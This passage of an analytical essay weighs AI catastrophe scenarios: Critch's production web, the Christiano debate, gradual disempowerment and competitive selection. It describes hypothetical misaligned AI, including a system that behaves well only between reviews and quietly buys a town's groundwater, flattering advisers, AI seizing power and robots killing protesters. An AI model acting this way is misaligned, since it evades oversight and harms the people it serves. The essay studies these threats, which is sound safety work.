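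The removal test involves a much larger change, since it replaces every misaligned system at once. Critch's versions change who automates first and how the banks respond, but they all keep the opaque objectives that turn out to be incompatible with human survival. They give some reason to think that the order of automation matters little, but they aren't evidence that the ending would be the same if the systems did what their owners wanted.

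One reader also objected that Critch assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may resist. This would slow the process, but might not stop it if the automated companies had a large enough advantage.

### Why the chief executive would not tell the board

In comments on the post, the alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano argued that Critch had described ordinary misalignment. Christiano pointed out that an aligned company would also automate fully, join the web and produce as efficiently as it could but, unlike the companies in the story, would give its shareholders the proceeds if they asked. He asked at which decision an aligned company would act against its shareholders' interests, and why its automated chief executive would not explain the situation to the board.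 If food and oxygen were running short, he expected an aligned system to work as hard to secure them as the machines in the story work to build factories.

Another reader replied that companies already aim at a high share price, which is not the same as benefiting shareholders. A company can poison its own shareholders, for example. This gap between what owners ask for and what they want is real, but an honest AI system would help close it by telling shareholders about the poison.

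Critch answered that the board would have stopped asking. At first, he suggested, the directors and the automated chief executive hold regular "alignment check-ins", at which the directors correct its course. Then they notice that these meetings make the company slow, and they tell it to act more often without them. It may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less well, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. (Antitrust law may get in the way of one.)

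Suppose a company that refines metals for batteries has an automated chief executive that makes about 10,000 decisions a week. The directors review these decisions every week and usually reverse one. Each review delays large contracts by two days, and the company is losing customers to a rival that reviews its own system only once a quarter. The directors consider doing the same. Their system predicts that about 13 bad decisions, some of them hard to undo, will build up between quarterly reviews, and the directors believe it. They would prefer both companies to hold weekly reviews, but they cannot arrange that, so they vote for quarterly ones.

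Three weeks later, the system has a chance to buy the groundwater under a farming valley. The refinery could use the water, but people in several towns drink it, and the directors would refuse the deal if asked. Their next review is ten weeks away.

The system might buy the water because it does not realise that the towns depend on it. That would be incompetence. The directors would find out at the next review, and the company would give the water back.

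Or perhaps the system knows that the directors would refuse, and buys the water because nobody will look for ten weeks. Christiano would say this system was misaligned even before the vote. He considers a system that behaves well only when someone is checking, and that keeps its owners happy with each decision while drifting away from what they really want, a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. He also wouldn't accept the need for speed as an excuse, because an aligned system can act quickly and still hand things back when its owners ask.

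In another version, the system does nothing wrong. It tells the directors in a short message that the towns need the water, but that the rival will buy it if the company doesn't. This takes a few seconds and delays no contracts. The directors dislike the deal but approve it because the towns will lose their water either way.

Critch and Christiano disagree mainly about whether the system that exploits the gap between reviews was ever aligned. Critch sees it as highly but imperfectly aligned at first, then less aligned because competition leads the board to reduce its control. Christiano sees it as never aligned with the board's interests. Another participant suggested that the answer depends on how much work the reviews involve. If a small team could correct the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned to begin with. If correcting it took a large part of the effort that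 went into training it, Christiano's description would fit better.

Christiano's argument seems stronger here. Competition may well force directors to give up long meetings, but an honest system could still warn them briefly before doing something they would hate. The directors in the production web cannot tell whether their companies are serving people, so their systems must either be hiding something or not understand this themselves.

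But his argument does not cover directors who read the warning and approve the deal anyway. If ten thousand boards do this, water and farmland could run short even though every system is honest and every director is informed. This is a tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin something they share because no one gains by holding back alone. Kosoy thought aligned systems might find a solution, since companies could ask them to design agreements and the systems would have an incentive to become able to cooperate with each other. But Christiano agreed with Critch that an aligned system would not automatically succeed at bargaining.

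### Whether small errors multiply

Critch also thought Christiano was wrong to treat alignment as something a system either has or lacks, rather than as a matter of degree. He thinks it unsafe to treat numbers very close to 1 as exactly 1. Multiplying 1 by itself a million times still gives 1, but 0.9999 to the millionth power is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the product falls by half after only about 7,000 multiplications.

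The arithmetic is correct, but its implications depend on what the 0.9999 measures. In the refining company, it could be the chance that the directors would approve of any given decision, since they reverse one in 10,000. Out of a million decisions, they would almost certainly disapprove of at least one, but the expected number is only 100. The company is in serious trouble only if a single bad decision can be disastrous and nobody can reverse it.

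Errors are more dangerous if each one carries over into the next decision. Suppose each decision leaves a system with 99.99 per cent of the alignment it had before, and each check-in by the directors restores full alignment. How far the system drifts then depends on how often the directors check.

| Decisions between check-ins | Alignment left just before a check-in |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
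| 10,000 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0% |

A company that corrects its errors after every 1,000 decisions stays above about 90 per cent however long it operates. In Critch's arithmetic, errors therefore compound without limit only if directors stop correcting them, which he expects competition to make them do.

The errors also have to push in the same direction. If each decision moves a company 0.0001 off course at random, most of the errors cancel out, and after a million decisions the company is typically about 0.1 off course. Competition could well push the errors in one direction, since boards under pressure will be more willing to tolerate a system that is too ruthless than one that is too slow.

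A well-aligned system might also correct itself by noticing that it has drifted and asking for help. Critch considered the possibility that systems that start close enough to perfect alignment would tend to move closer, but he doubted many would start close enough. Neither he nor Christiano had evidence to settle this.

Small errors could also grow without any long chain of decisions. On the *Clearer Thinking* podcast, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that slight deviations in a weak system can become very large once the system is smarter. He compared this to the human taste for sugar and fat, which led our ancestors to eat healthily but later led people to invent Oreos. If Soares is right, weekly reviews of a weak system might find almost nothing wrong with it. That would be a reason to worry about systems that seem nearly aligned, but any resulting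 disaster would be due to misalignment.

### Honest advisers and the governments they advise

Carl Shulman, who helped write *Racing to the Precipice*, asked what governments would be doing in the meantime. He assumed only that alignment works well enough that a leader's own AI would not lie blatantly about the coming extermination of humanity. Very capable AI advisers would then tell the leaders of the major powers that war, or havens for unregulated AI, would probably kill them along with everyone else.

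Only a few governments would need to be persuaded. By Shulman's figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan accounted for more than $40 trillion of a world economy of over $130 trillion, and China for more than $14 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated. These powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than imminent extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. They could also sacrifice a lot economically and still stay ahead of smaller competitors. Shulman expected them to treat the threat more like nuclear war than climate change, because their leaders would be trying to save their own lives.

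In the refining example, the government's advisers would report that thousands of water purchases were together causing a famine. The government could then ban the purchases for every company at once, which the directors wanted but could not arrange. In Critch's version with automated banks, regulation fails because countries undercut each other's rules. Shulman's answer would work there only if the largest economies agreed not to undercut one another's rules and to use their power against any smaller country that undercut them.

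Critch replied with a story about gradual change. Two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. Within A, a group emerges that cares more about business efficiency, and its methods give A a small advantage. No single change is large enough to make the leaders of A and B negotiate. By the time B feels threatened, A's leaders have little remaining power over the group, and B lets a similar group grow within its own culture. The AI in this story can be perfectly obedient to the people who favour efficiency.

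Christiano did not see why such people would win. Those who care about human flourishing can also invest for the future, and he calculated that they would lose influence only very slowly if they did so while still providing for people. It is also unclear why the slide would go unnoticed. Leaders with honest advisers could ask where current trends were heading without waiting for an alarming event. But governments had reliable forecasts of climate change and still did too little. Shulman's comparison with nuclear war is most convincing when the danger is sudden and leaders expect to die themselves. A forecast that people may run short of farmland in forty years would put much less pressure on them.

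Shulman acknowledged that the balance could change if AI allowed small companies or countries to match the superpowers, or to acquire weapons of mass destruction, before the superpowers could prevent it. He also conceded that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks even if both had aligned advisers, although he thought they probably would not. His narrower claim was that competition between company boards could not lead to extinction without an extreme failure of alignment in both companies and governments.

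This concession matters as much to the removal test as the argument does. Two governments that keep racing after hearing an accurate warning are in the same position as North and South. Honest advice can end a race that depends on ignorance, but it helps much less when each government understands the danger and fears its rival more.

### Critch's estimates, then and now

Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that American and Chinese cultures would not race to the bottom, and gave his own estimates. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control over their technology, and the safety of its economic activities, until humanity unintentionally went extinct. He saw at most about a 3 per cent chance that a single power or system would take over the world. He said both figures had fallen significantly over the previous three years or so because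 computer scientists had become more willing to discuss the harms of their work and governments were pushing to regulate technology companies.

By October 2024 he was far more pessimistic. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he gave a 35 per cent chance that people would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result. He gave a further 50 per cent chance to "industrial dehumanization", in which industries gradually automate until they can sustain an economy without people, followed by human extinction through pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. He confirmed in the comments that the two figures do not overlap, so he put the chance of human extinction by 2050 at 85 per cent. The figures imply that if people avoid losing control of the first systems, which he thought 65 per cent likely, there is still a 77 per cent chance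 (50 out of 65) that they die out through industrial dehumanization.

The two sets of estimates are not strictly comparable, because the 10 per cent was a minimum and losing control of an early system is a broader event than a takeover by a single power. Critch also did not derive the later figures from a model. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine such odds and that people mean different things by "doom". David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, put the chance of doom by 2100 at 70–80 per cent in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, but he was counting the destruction of much of what humanity values, even without extinction.

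By 2024 Critch had also changed his account of what would drive the process. In 2021 he had stressed boards that all wished the others would stop, but he now stressed people who would not mind if it continued. He expected 1–10 per cent of humanity to tolerate an economy without people, and to gain power from it until they too died and machines replaced them. He called their attitude "successionism". Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he thought that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. The AI in this account may be entirely obedient, so better alignment would not help.

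This avoids Christiano's objection but makes the scenario partly one of misuse. Critch's successionists have several motives. Some think humanity deserves to be destroyed, and the removal test replaces them along with other malicious actors. Others are selfish or short-sighted, and Critch compares them to tobacco and oil executives. The test leaves this group in place because they accept other people's deaths without intending them. Critch doesn't estimate how many successionists belong to each group, so his 50 per cent cannot be divided between misuse and competition.

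A reader in those comments raised an objection much like Shulman's. The reader argued that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold a large majority of economic and political power, so the hard part would be agreeing that extinction was coming and what to do about it. AI could help with both, and if the process took years there would be time to use it. Critch's remedy is to strengthen industries that serve people and not machines, such as healthcare and agriculture, so that they have the money and the motive to lobby for human survival. Another reader asked how they could keep this up without economic, political or military power. Critch replied that people must, almost by definition, keep some economic or political power over machines to survive.

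Christiano and Critch have both warned of disaster from AI, but they disagree about how much of the danger would remain if each system served its owner. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

### What an aligned production web could still do

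Rohin Shah, who summarised Critch's post for an alignment research newsletter, thought the production web story needed failures of both alignment and coordination, and would stop being plausible if people largely fixed either one. Critch agreed. The story therefore combines two causes, with competition leading companies to hand over control and misalignment preventing them from getting it back.

A more recent retelling depends on misalignment at least as much. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes robots that win legal rights, join the workforce as persons and come to outnumber people as consumers and voters. Solar panels for the robots then become more profitable than crops, and most people starve. Nobody starts out planning to kill humanity, but the robots have stopped working for any human operator, and when some people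 protest violently, the robots kill them as pests. This ending would not follow if every robot still did what a human operator intended.

Aligned companies would serve their shareholders, the group Christiano asked about, but could still do great harm to people who own no shares. Those people would depend on wages, which automation may end, or on governments that tax the owners and protect land and water. If competition for investment led governments to give up these taxes and protections, as in the version with automated banks, aligned companies could buy up what poorer people need to live. Because the owners would remain in control, this would be a concentration of power, and it would lead to mass deaths if the owners cared too little about everyone else to prevent them.

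The production web as written therefore depends on misaligned systems, and the version with successionists depends partly on malicious actors. With aligned systems and no malicious actors, competition between companies could cause a catastrophe only if governments also failed to restrain it. The most likely reason for that failure is that the governments were competing too, since their own advisers would be warning them of the danger.

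## Gradual loss of human influence over economy, culture and state

Aligned companies could cause a catastrophe only if governments failed to restrain them, so it matters why governments protect their citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that they do so partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Companies likewise need workers and customers, and a religion or a style of music spreads only if people take it up. Once AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions could stop serving people even if nobody decides that they should and no AI system tries to seize power.

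On this account, people influence institutions partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly by being needed. A company that relies on human work has to keep its workers healthy and willing enough to come back, and a ruler who needs soldiers has to give orders they will obey. AI removes the need for people, which also weakens their deliberate acts. For example, a strike puts no pressure on an employer who doesn't need the strikers' work.

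In the United States, according to Kulveit and colleagues, labour receives about 60 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. These shares overlap because one measures income and the other spending, and wages pay for much of what consumers buy. If wages disappeared, most people would lose their influence as workers and as customers at the same time.

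Competition makes the gradual loss of human influence hard to stop. A company that keeps people in jobs that machines do better has higher costs than its rivals, and a state that slows automation to protect its citizens may end up with a smaller economy and a weaker army. In culture, AI systems could produce most of the stories, arguments and companionship that people consume. Until now, beliefs that ruined the people who held them tended to become less common, because cultures needed productive members. AI could keep spreading such beliefs even if they ruined the people who held them.

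Losses in one area also make the others worse. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that favour automation. A public used to AI advice may come to see human officials as slow and unreliable. People usually rely on politics to correct the economy, and on public opinion to correct politics, but neither would work well if all three had changed together.

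Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose most of their share of influence but may live comfortably, perhaps better than they do now. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even what they need to live. Relative disempowerment can still be a catastrophe, since even people with enough to eat may permanently lose the ability to steer their future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) limits this kind of catastrophe to cases where people lose their practical influence and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. Delegating decisions is not enough, because people routinely do so while keeping the power to change the rules.

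Countries that live on oil money give some idea of what happens when a government doesn't depend on its citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that such governments have little incentive to look after their people, and that governments that taxed AI instead of workers would be in the same position. It says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have shared a good deal of oil money with their citizens while giving them little say in government. These two countries are better evidence of relative disempowerment than of absolute disempowerment. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has avoided both.

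### Where the money goes

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a reply to the paper, Tom Davidson accepted that people may stop earning wages but pointed out that the income would then go to the machines' owners, who are people.

To illustrate his point, suppose 1,000 people share wages equally and 100 of them own all the companies, land and machines. After replacing worn-out equipment, the economy produces 100 units a year, of which 60 go to wages and 40 to owners. AI then takes over all the work and doubles output to 200. A company still pays for chips and electricity, but it buys them from other companies that the same 100 people own.

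| Yearly income | Before automation | After automation, no tax | After automation, 30% tax shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 owners | 46 | 200 | 146 |
| The other 900 people | 54 | 0 | 54 |
| AI systems | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 200 |

People as a group receive all the income in every column, but the columns differ in which people receive it. Without a tax, 900 people have nothing, and with a 30 per cent tax those 900 have exactly what they had before. Machines don't acquire money by doing all the work, so an argument that starts from vanishing wages leads to power concentrating among fewer people, unless something else moves income from people to AI.

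Humans could lose control of wealth if misaligned AI managers spent their owners' money on other things, or if the law let AI systems earn and own property. Davidson doubted that AI ownership would matter much, because AI systems are so easy to copy that competition would push an AI's wages down towards the cost of running it, leaving little to save. Governments could tax the rest. One of the paper's authors answered that companies face competition too, and some still make large profits, reinvest them and gain lasting advantages. But a company needs owners. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes special companies for AI agents to act through, notes that a human owner would not want the company's assets to serve the AI's own aims.

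Kulveit raised the separate difficulty that people would depend much more on the state. Property is only as secure as the government that enforces it. In the last column of the table, the 900 get their entire income from one law. A co-author added that someone who loses their savings but can still work does not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension might. The co-author also noted that in 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with an AI adviser. Another reader replied that the same rules would keep out most AI systems. Davidson concluded that the rules favoured concentrating power among the people allowed to invest.

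That conclusion seems right. These answers give good reasons to fear for the 900, but they don't explain how the 100 would lose control of what they own.

### Whether the people at the top would lose power too

Davidson found it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose power if alignment were solved. They are few enough to negotiate with each other, and Davidson, like Shulman, supposed that they could have truthful AI advisers.

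Kulveit doubts that such people control their institutions even today. He thinks the person nominally in charge of a state or large company often serves it more than they control it, and that institutions will align their AI systems to the institution's interests. His example is the British tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from customs collectors of about the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in what was collected and could spend the money, but the office now only collects it in his name.

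A reader objected that kings did not lose their power gradually or unnoticed. Charles I of England was beheaded after fighting Parliament, James II lost his throne, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British monarchs gave up most of their remaining power peacefully because they could see that the alternative was being overthrown. By this reading, the AI equivalent would be a violent takeover of some countries followed by the surrender of others. The example is also weak because the power the kings lost went to other people, so it shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but not that everyone can lose power at once.

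Kulveit also asked whom a government's AI systems would be aligned with. If they serve the American state as an institution, he expects officials to end up approving decisions they no longer really make. If they serve the president personally, the republic turns into a dictatorship, which he expects both the state and its citizens to resist.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with Kulveit and Krueger, arguing that people in power would not choose the first arrangement, in which directors and shareholders give up control to an AI that serves the company's "mission" instead of them. He thinks they are too shrewd for that. They could ask their AI systems what each way of running the company would lead to, and vote against any that left them powerless. Greenblatt stressed that this requires no agreement between rivals, only that people look after their own power. One of the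 paper's authors replied that an AI adviser might refuse to help someone reform the government if other AI systems loyal to that government were watching. An adviser that refused for this reason would not be fully aligned with the person asking. It would also be serving whoever controls the AI systems watching it, which again suggests power concentration.

Krueger describes a simple model of the competition in which two teams of people and AI systems, A and B, compete for a week and only the more powerful team survives. The people in A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in B ask for the same, but only if they are sure to stay in charge. Krueger predicts that A will survive and that its people will no longer be in power.

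Greenblatt would change the second instruction so that the people in B tell their AI to make *them* as powerful as possible. It could then compete in the same way as A's AI and defer to them only about how to use the winnings in the long run. B's people will probably lose if staying in charge means approving every decision. If it means only having the final say over what the team has gained, it puts them at almost no disadvantage, provided that their AI is aligned and that they can trust it without long checks. Krueger, as before, doubts that such checks will ever be easy.

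The researchers behind the paper have also claimed that people might lose out even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative. One of them said he was not certain of this, and that it depended on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. In an arms race between small states, for instance, clever AI diplomats might compete to be the first to commit to extreme demands. Less clever diplomats might refuse a complicated power-sharing deal for fear that it would eventually disempower them.

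He compared people's situation to that of monkeys in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some monkeys have human representatives who argue sincerely for them. But other people and organisations in the city care only about their own growth and bid ever more for the land. The representatives cannot earn as much as their rivals, and eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell the forest.

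If every AI system is aligned, however, then every human in the analogy's city works for some monkey or group of monkeys, and the humans who buy the forest buy it for their own monkeys. Most monkeys may still lose their homes, but some end up owning the city, unless the rivalry between the humans who represent them destroys everything. The point about diplomats is harder to answer. Aligned negotiators can fail, and a failed negotiation between armed states could kill a very large number of people, though that would be a war rather than a gradual loss of influence.

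### Davidson's estimate and his case against it

Davidson guessed that total human disempowerment with alignment solved is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He had spent a couple of days on the paper and called his notes very rough, so the figure mainly reflects how unconvincing he found its arguments. One of the paper's authors objected that a risk doesn't have to match the largest ones to be worth considering, and Davidson qualified his summary.

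Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. In the version he found more natural, about 20 companies sell AI systems that don't seek power but are somewhat misaligned. To compete, people have to use systems that give them a little value and spend over 99 per cent of the resources on what the AI prefers. They come to believe things that justify this, such as that an AI's preferences matter as much as theirs. Davidson thought the story was coherent but doubted that such mild misalignment would last, since people could set millions of AI systems to work on fixing it.

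In his version with alignment solved, companies know how to make truthful AI, but customers prefer AI that praises them and their political side. Truthful systems also embarrass the companies that make them. So companies stop selling them, then stop using them, and come to believe that their other products are trustworthy. Governments likewise choose systems that justify what they already want to do. When disaster approaches, nothing warns people about it. A few people who still want the truth may keep their own wealth, but they hold less than 1 per cent of the total and lose every vote.

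Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though he still did not think it likely. AI has to be truthful about things that people can check, and he thought this honesty might carry over to other subjects. Company employees would also have strong reasons to want truthful systems for themselves.

The story is weaker under the removal test, where the flatterers count as misaligned and are all replaced with systems that give the warning. People could still hear the warning and ignore it, but everyone would have to do so, including those who stood to lose the most power.

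One of the paper's authors suggested that even powerful people might give up power to AI, by accepting a deal in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let their AI take over. If enough people took such deals, others would have to follow to keep up. Davidson answered that they could hand over to an AI that represented their interests instead. If aligned AI is as capable and as cheap as any other, people gain nothing by giving power away, so the deal makes sense only if AI that works for itself has an advantage. The same author said he worried mainly about a large trade-off between safety and performance, which would lead people to use misaligned systems even though they knew how to build aligned ones.

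### When people can still switch the machines off

*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) assumes less than full alignment. It supposes that people know how to build AI systems that shut down when asked and do roughly what their "principals" (the people with access to the off switch) want. GideonF wrote it as a project in the MATS training programme, with Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and Duvenaud as mentors, so it develops their argument and is not an independent check on it. It describes eight ways people might still permanently lose influence. The last column below applies the third step of the removal test to each.

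| Pathway | How people could lose influence for good | If every system were fully aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power | A few principals hold the off switches, and strikes and protests no longer affect them | Still possible, with a few people in control |
| Voluntary handover | Principals give up the off switch because they think AI deserves power, or fear that someone will misuse the switch | Still possible, by choice |
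| Takeover | A later system proves misaligned and seizes power | Would not happen |
| Legal rights | Laws protect AI from shutdown, or let it vote and own property | Still possible, but AI would use its rights as its operators intended |
| Cultural change | AI-made culture persuades people to accept the loss | Depends on what operators want people to believe |
| Dependence | Society could not survive a shutdown | People could redirect the systems without shutting them down |
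| Costly veto | Organisations that ever overrule their AI lose to those that never do | Still possible if overruling is slow or expensive |
| Failed coordination | No principal will give up an advantage that rivals keep | Still possible |

The last two pathways depend mostly on competition. GideonF suggests that coordination could be a prisoner's dilemma that the principals play only once. Each principal does best if the others rein in their AI systems first, because its own automated organisation can then outcompete theirs before it reins in its own systems. Davidson expected a repeated game, in which rivals can punish each other for cheating and cooperation can last.

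With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, cooperation is much easier if neither side can win permanently in one move. Two sides that always restrain themselves get 3 points each per round. A side that cheats gets 4 points once, and then 1 point per round if its rival never trusts it again. If a side values the next round at *d* times the present one, restraint is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total and cheating is worth 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good whenever *d* is one third or more, which is not demanding. But if a single cheat removes the rival for good, the cheater gets 4 points in every round and no value of *d* makes restraint worthwhile.

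David Manheim, a researcher who commented on the project, objected that "disempowerment" implies losing control that people now have. Even in a democracy, a majority of citizens usually cannot make a company switch off a data centre just by wanting it to, and companies and wealthy people already hold much of the power. Krueger replied that he sees the process as a continuation of older trends, whereas Duvenaud would stress how much changes once people become redundant. Manheim's objection is a good reason to ask for measurements of how much influence people have.

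In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) recommend tracking how many people remain in "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a matter, because no single change may look catastrophic. For example, if AI systems hold four seats on a committee of nine that decides by majority, they need at least one person's support to win a vote. A fifth seat lets them decide everything alone, although giving it to them looks no different from giving them the fourth. If the AI systems were aligned, whoever operated them would control their votes. Moon and Boudreaux also advise organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary skills and knowledge.

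There is little direct evidence so far that competition selects against human influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people use language models, argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If people in the winning teams let AI lead them to values they would not endorse on their own, important work could drift away from human values while people still seemed to be doing it. This is a prediction about competition, but the study's evidence concerns individual conversations.

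### Resistance, and disasters with many causes

In the scenario described so far, most people lose their influence without much resistance. Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this is unrealistic. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but omit feedback that would slow it. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Some workers already strike over AI, and those whose jobs it now threatens are often skilled professionals who may be better able to organise.

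Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on AI, facing a resistance movement of people who have lost their jobs or independence. He also expects countries to diverge because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions, which would make a smooth worldwide disempowerment less likely. He uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval that people cause because they expect advanced AI, which could happen before the AI arrives.

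His history shows that people resist, but it doesn't show that they usually win, and he acknowledges that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Strikes also work best while employers still need workers, so the most effective time to resist may be before most people feel threatened. Resistance might also replace a slow loss of influence with a violent conflict, which could itself be a catastrophe.

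In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI, guesses that the most likely bad outcome from advanced AI is a "hot mess" with no single cause, less orderly than any of these scenarios. He compares it to the First World War. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, data centre construction slows, and companies reserve scarce computing power for their richest clients. A terrorist attack then leads the US government to keep new models for itself. The United States and China grow afraid of each other's secret programmes, until one side is tempted to strike first.

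Barak thinks a good outcome is more likely than not. He considers the "hot mess" the most likely of the dangers, which is unsurprising because it includes any combination of the others. His example shows a limit of the removal test. Removing the terrorists (misuse) and the internal models that act without permission (misalignment) would prevent this particular sequence of events, but that may not help much if many other sequences also lead to disaster.

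### Power concentration without a plot

If the 100 owners in the simple economy keep everything and the other 900 people depend on their goodwill, most people no longer steer their own future. It seems right to call this a catastrophe if the loss is permanent, though this is not obvious, since nobody has to die and people as a group still steer their future. Control by a tenth of the people seems too little to make the outcome safe. Barak similarly rejects a future under a small group of unelected people, even if everyone is materially well off.

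Permanence is the hardest condition to meet. Past ruling classes needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. Owners with automated armies and offices would not need anyone's cooperation. Voting might still protect the other 900, who have nine votes in ten and good reason to support the 30 per cent tax. Barak therefore thinks a permanent underclass could not last while democracy survived. He worries more that officials could use AI against political opponents, since an AI system would not leak, blow the whistle or resign as a human might.

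Using AI to crush opponents is misuse, but people can lose influence gradually without any misuse. Davidson describes elites who let markets and culture take their course and end up in control without trying to seize it. Owners might press for a lower tax because they sincerely believe that high taxes drive investment abroad, and the government might agree. Neither intends serious harm, so there is nobody to replace in the removal test. If the 900 demanded their income back and the owners ordered automated police to keep them poor and powerless, that would be misuse. A slow concentration of power might therefore start innocently and later need misuse to become permanent. It could also become permanent without violence if the 900 had no means of pressure left and the owners refused their demand.

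The last step of the test is to remove competition. A company with no rivals would still replace its workers if machines were cheaper, and its owners would collect all the income. Competition speeds up automation, but wages can disappear without it. Competition between countries matters more, because a government that fears losing its AI companies to a neighbour may not dare to tax them. If all the governments would otherwise have shared the income, automation leads to a lasting concentration of power because of their rivalry.

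The scenario in which every human being loses influence seems to require misaligned systems or leaders who knowingly give their power away. Power can become concentrated without misaligned AI or malicious people, but this depends on who owns the machines and what the law makes the owners share. Competition is responsible only where it prevents governments from making owners share.

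## Competition that favours those who spend nothing on people

Some owners would share their wealth even if no government made them. But an owner who spends money feeding or housing people can't also spend it on new factories, so the wealth of an owner who reinvests everything will grow faster. However small the difference, the owner who reinvests everything will eventually hold nearly all the wealth. According to this selection argument, people who want only growth could end up controlling the world, even if nobody changes their mind and every AI system obeys its owner.

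*Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) illustrates the idea with a laboratory experiment. In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a virus's genetic material into a solution that contained everything it needed to copy itself, and repeatedly moved a little of the mixture into fresh solution. The strands no longer had to infect cells, and shorter strands copied faster. After 74 transfers, the strands had lost more than four-fifths of their length. The essay predicts that as technology loosens the constraints on human bodies and minds, people will be tempted to discard whatever those constraints made necessary, and that those who refuse may be outcompeted.

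### What competition selects

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes what people might lose through such competition. In one scenario, people who live as software replace their mental abilities with better modules bought from specialists, until nobody conscious is left. In another, love, humour, art and play disappear because they take time that rivals spend working. These activities may have survived until now because they helped our ancestors attract mates and allies, and nothing guarantees that they will stay useful. Bostrom concludes that under some conditions the only remedy would be a worldwide policy that changed which ways of life succeed. He shows that such outcomes are possible without anyone being malicious, but he does not estimate how strong the pressure towards them would be.

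In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) had already worked out a mechanism in detail for colonists spreading between stars. Suppose the stars are ten light years apart and ships fly at half the speed of light, so each trip takes 20 years. A patient colony grows for 100 years and then launches enough ships for ten to survive. A hasty colony launches after 40 years, and only one of its ships survives. The hasty colonists advance ten light years every 60 years, compared with every 120 for the patient ones, and so reach every new star first.

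In Hanson's model of space colonization, any colony that expects more than one of its ships to survive could launch them a little earlier and pull ahead. He therefore finds that at the leading edge, an average of one ship from each colony survives to found another. The colonists there spend everything they produce on moving forward. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns through a "cosmic commons" and leaves behind only what burns too slowly to be worth using.

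Hanson states that the result assumes colonists want different things and are free to act on those wants, the process lasts a long time, and nobody can enforce property rights in empty star systems, so whoever arrives first keeps them. *Space races* objects that if ships travel very long distances, there will be few generations of colonies, and selection may have too little time to work. Hanson (2008) wrote that our descendants' behaviour would depend on how strongly they coordinated during a crucial era.

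Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, extends the argument to competition in general. Whenever people compete over one thing, someone may get ahead by sacrificing another thing that they all value. The others then have to make the same sacrifice or lose, and everyone ends up about where they started, without the thing they gave up. Alexander thinks that spare resources, physical limits and coordination have so far kept competition from forcing people to give up everything they value. He expects technology to erode the first two. For example, employers cannot make people work without sleep, but they could run machines all night. He thinks technology could greatly improve coordination, but might also make it impossible.

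The essay explains the direction of the pressure better than its strength. Most competitors have some slack, and many companies that treat their workers well have survived for decades. The other people involved also affect which behaviour competition rewards. If scientists give more credit to colleagues whose standards are slightly stricter than average, careful work becomes an advantage, and each scientist can raise their standards without waiting for all the others to agree.

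*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) treats the AI systems themselves as the competitors. Natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions because developers build many different ones, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that do well. Millions of generations of AI systems could pass within a human lifetime.

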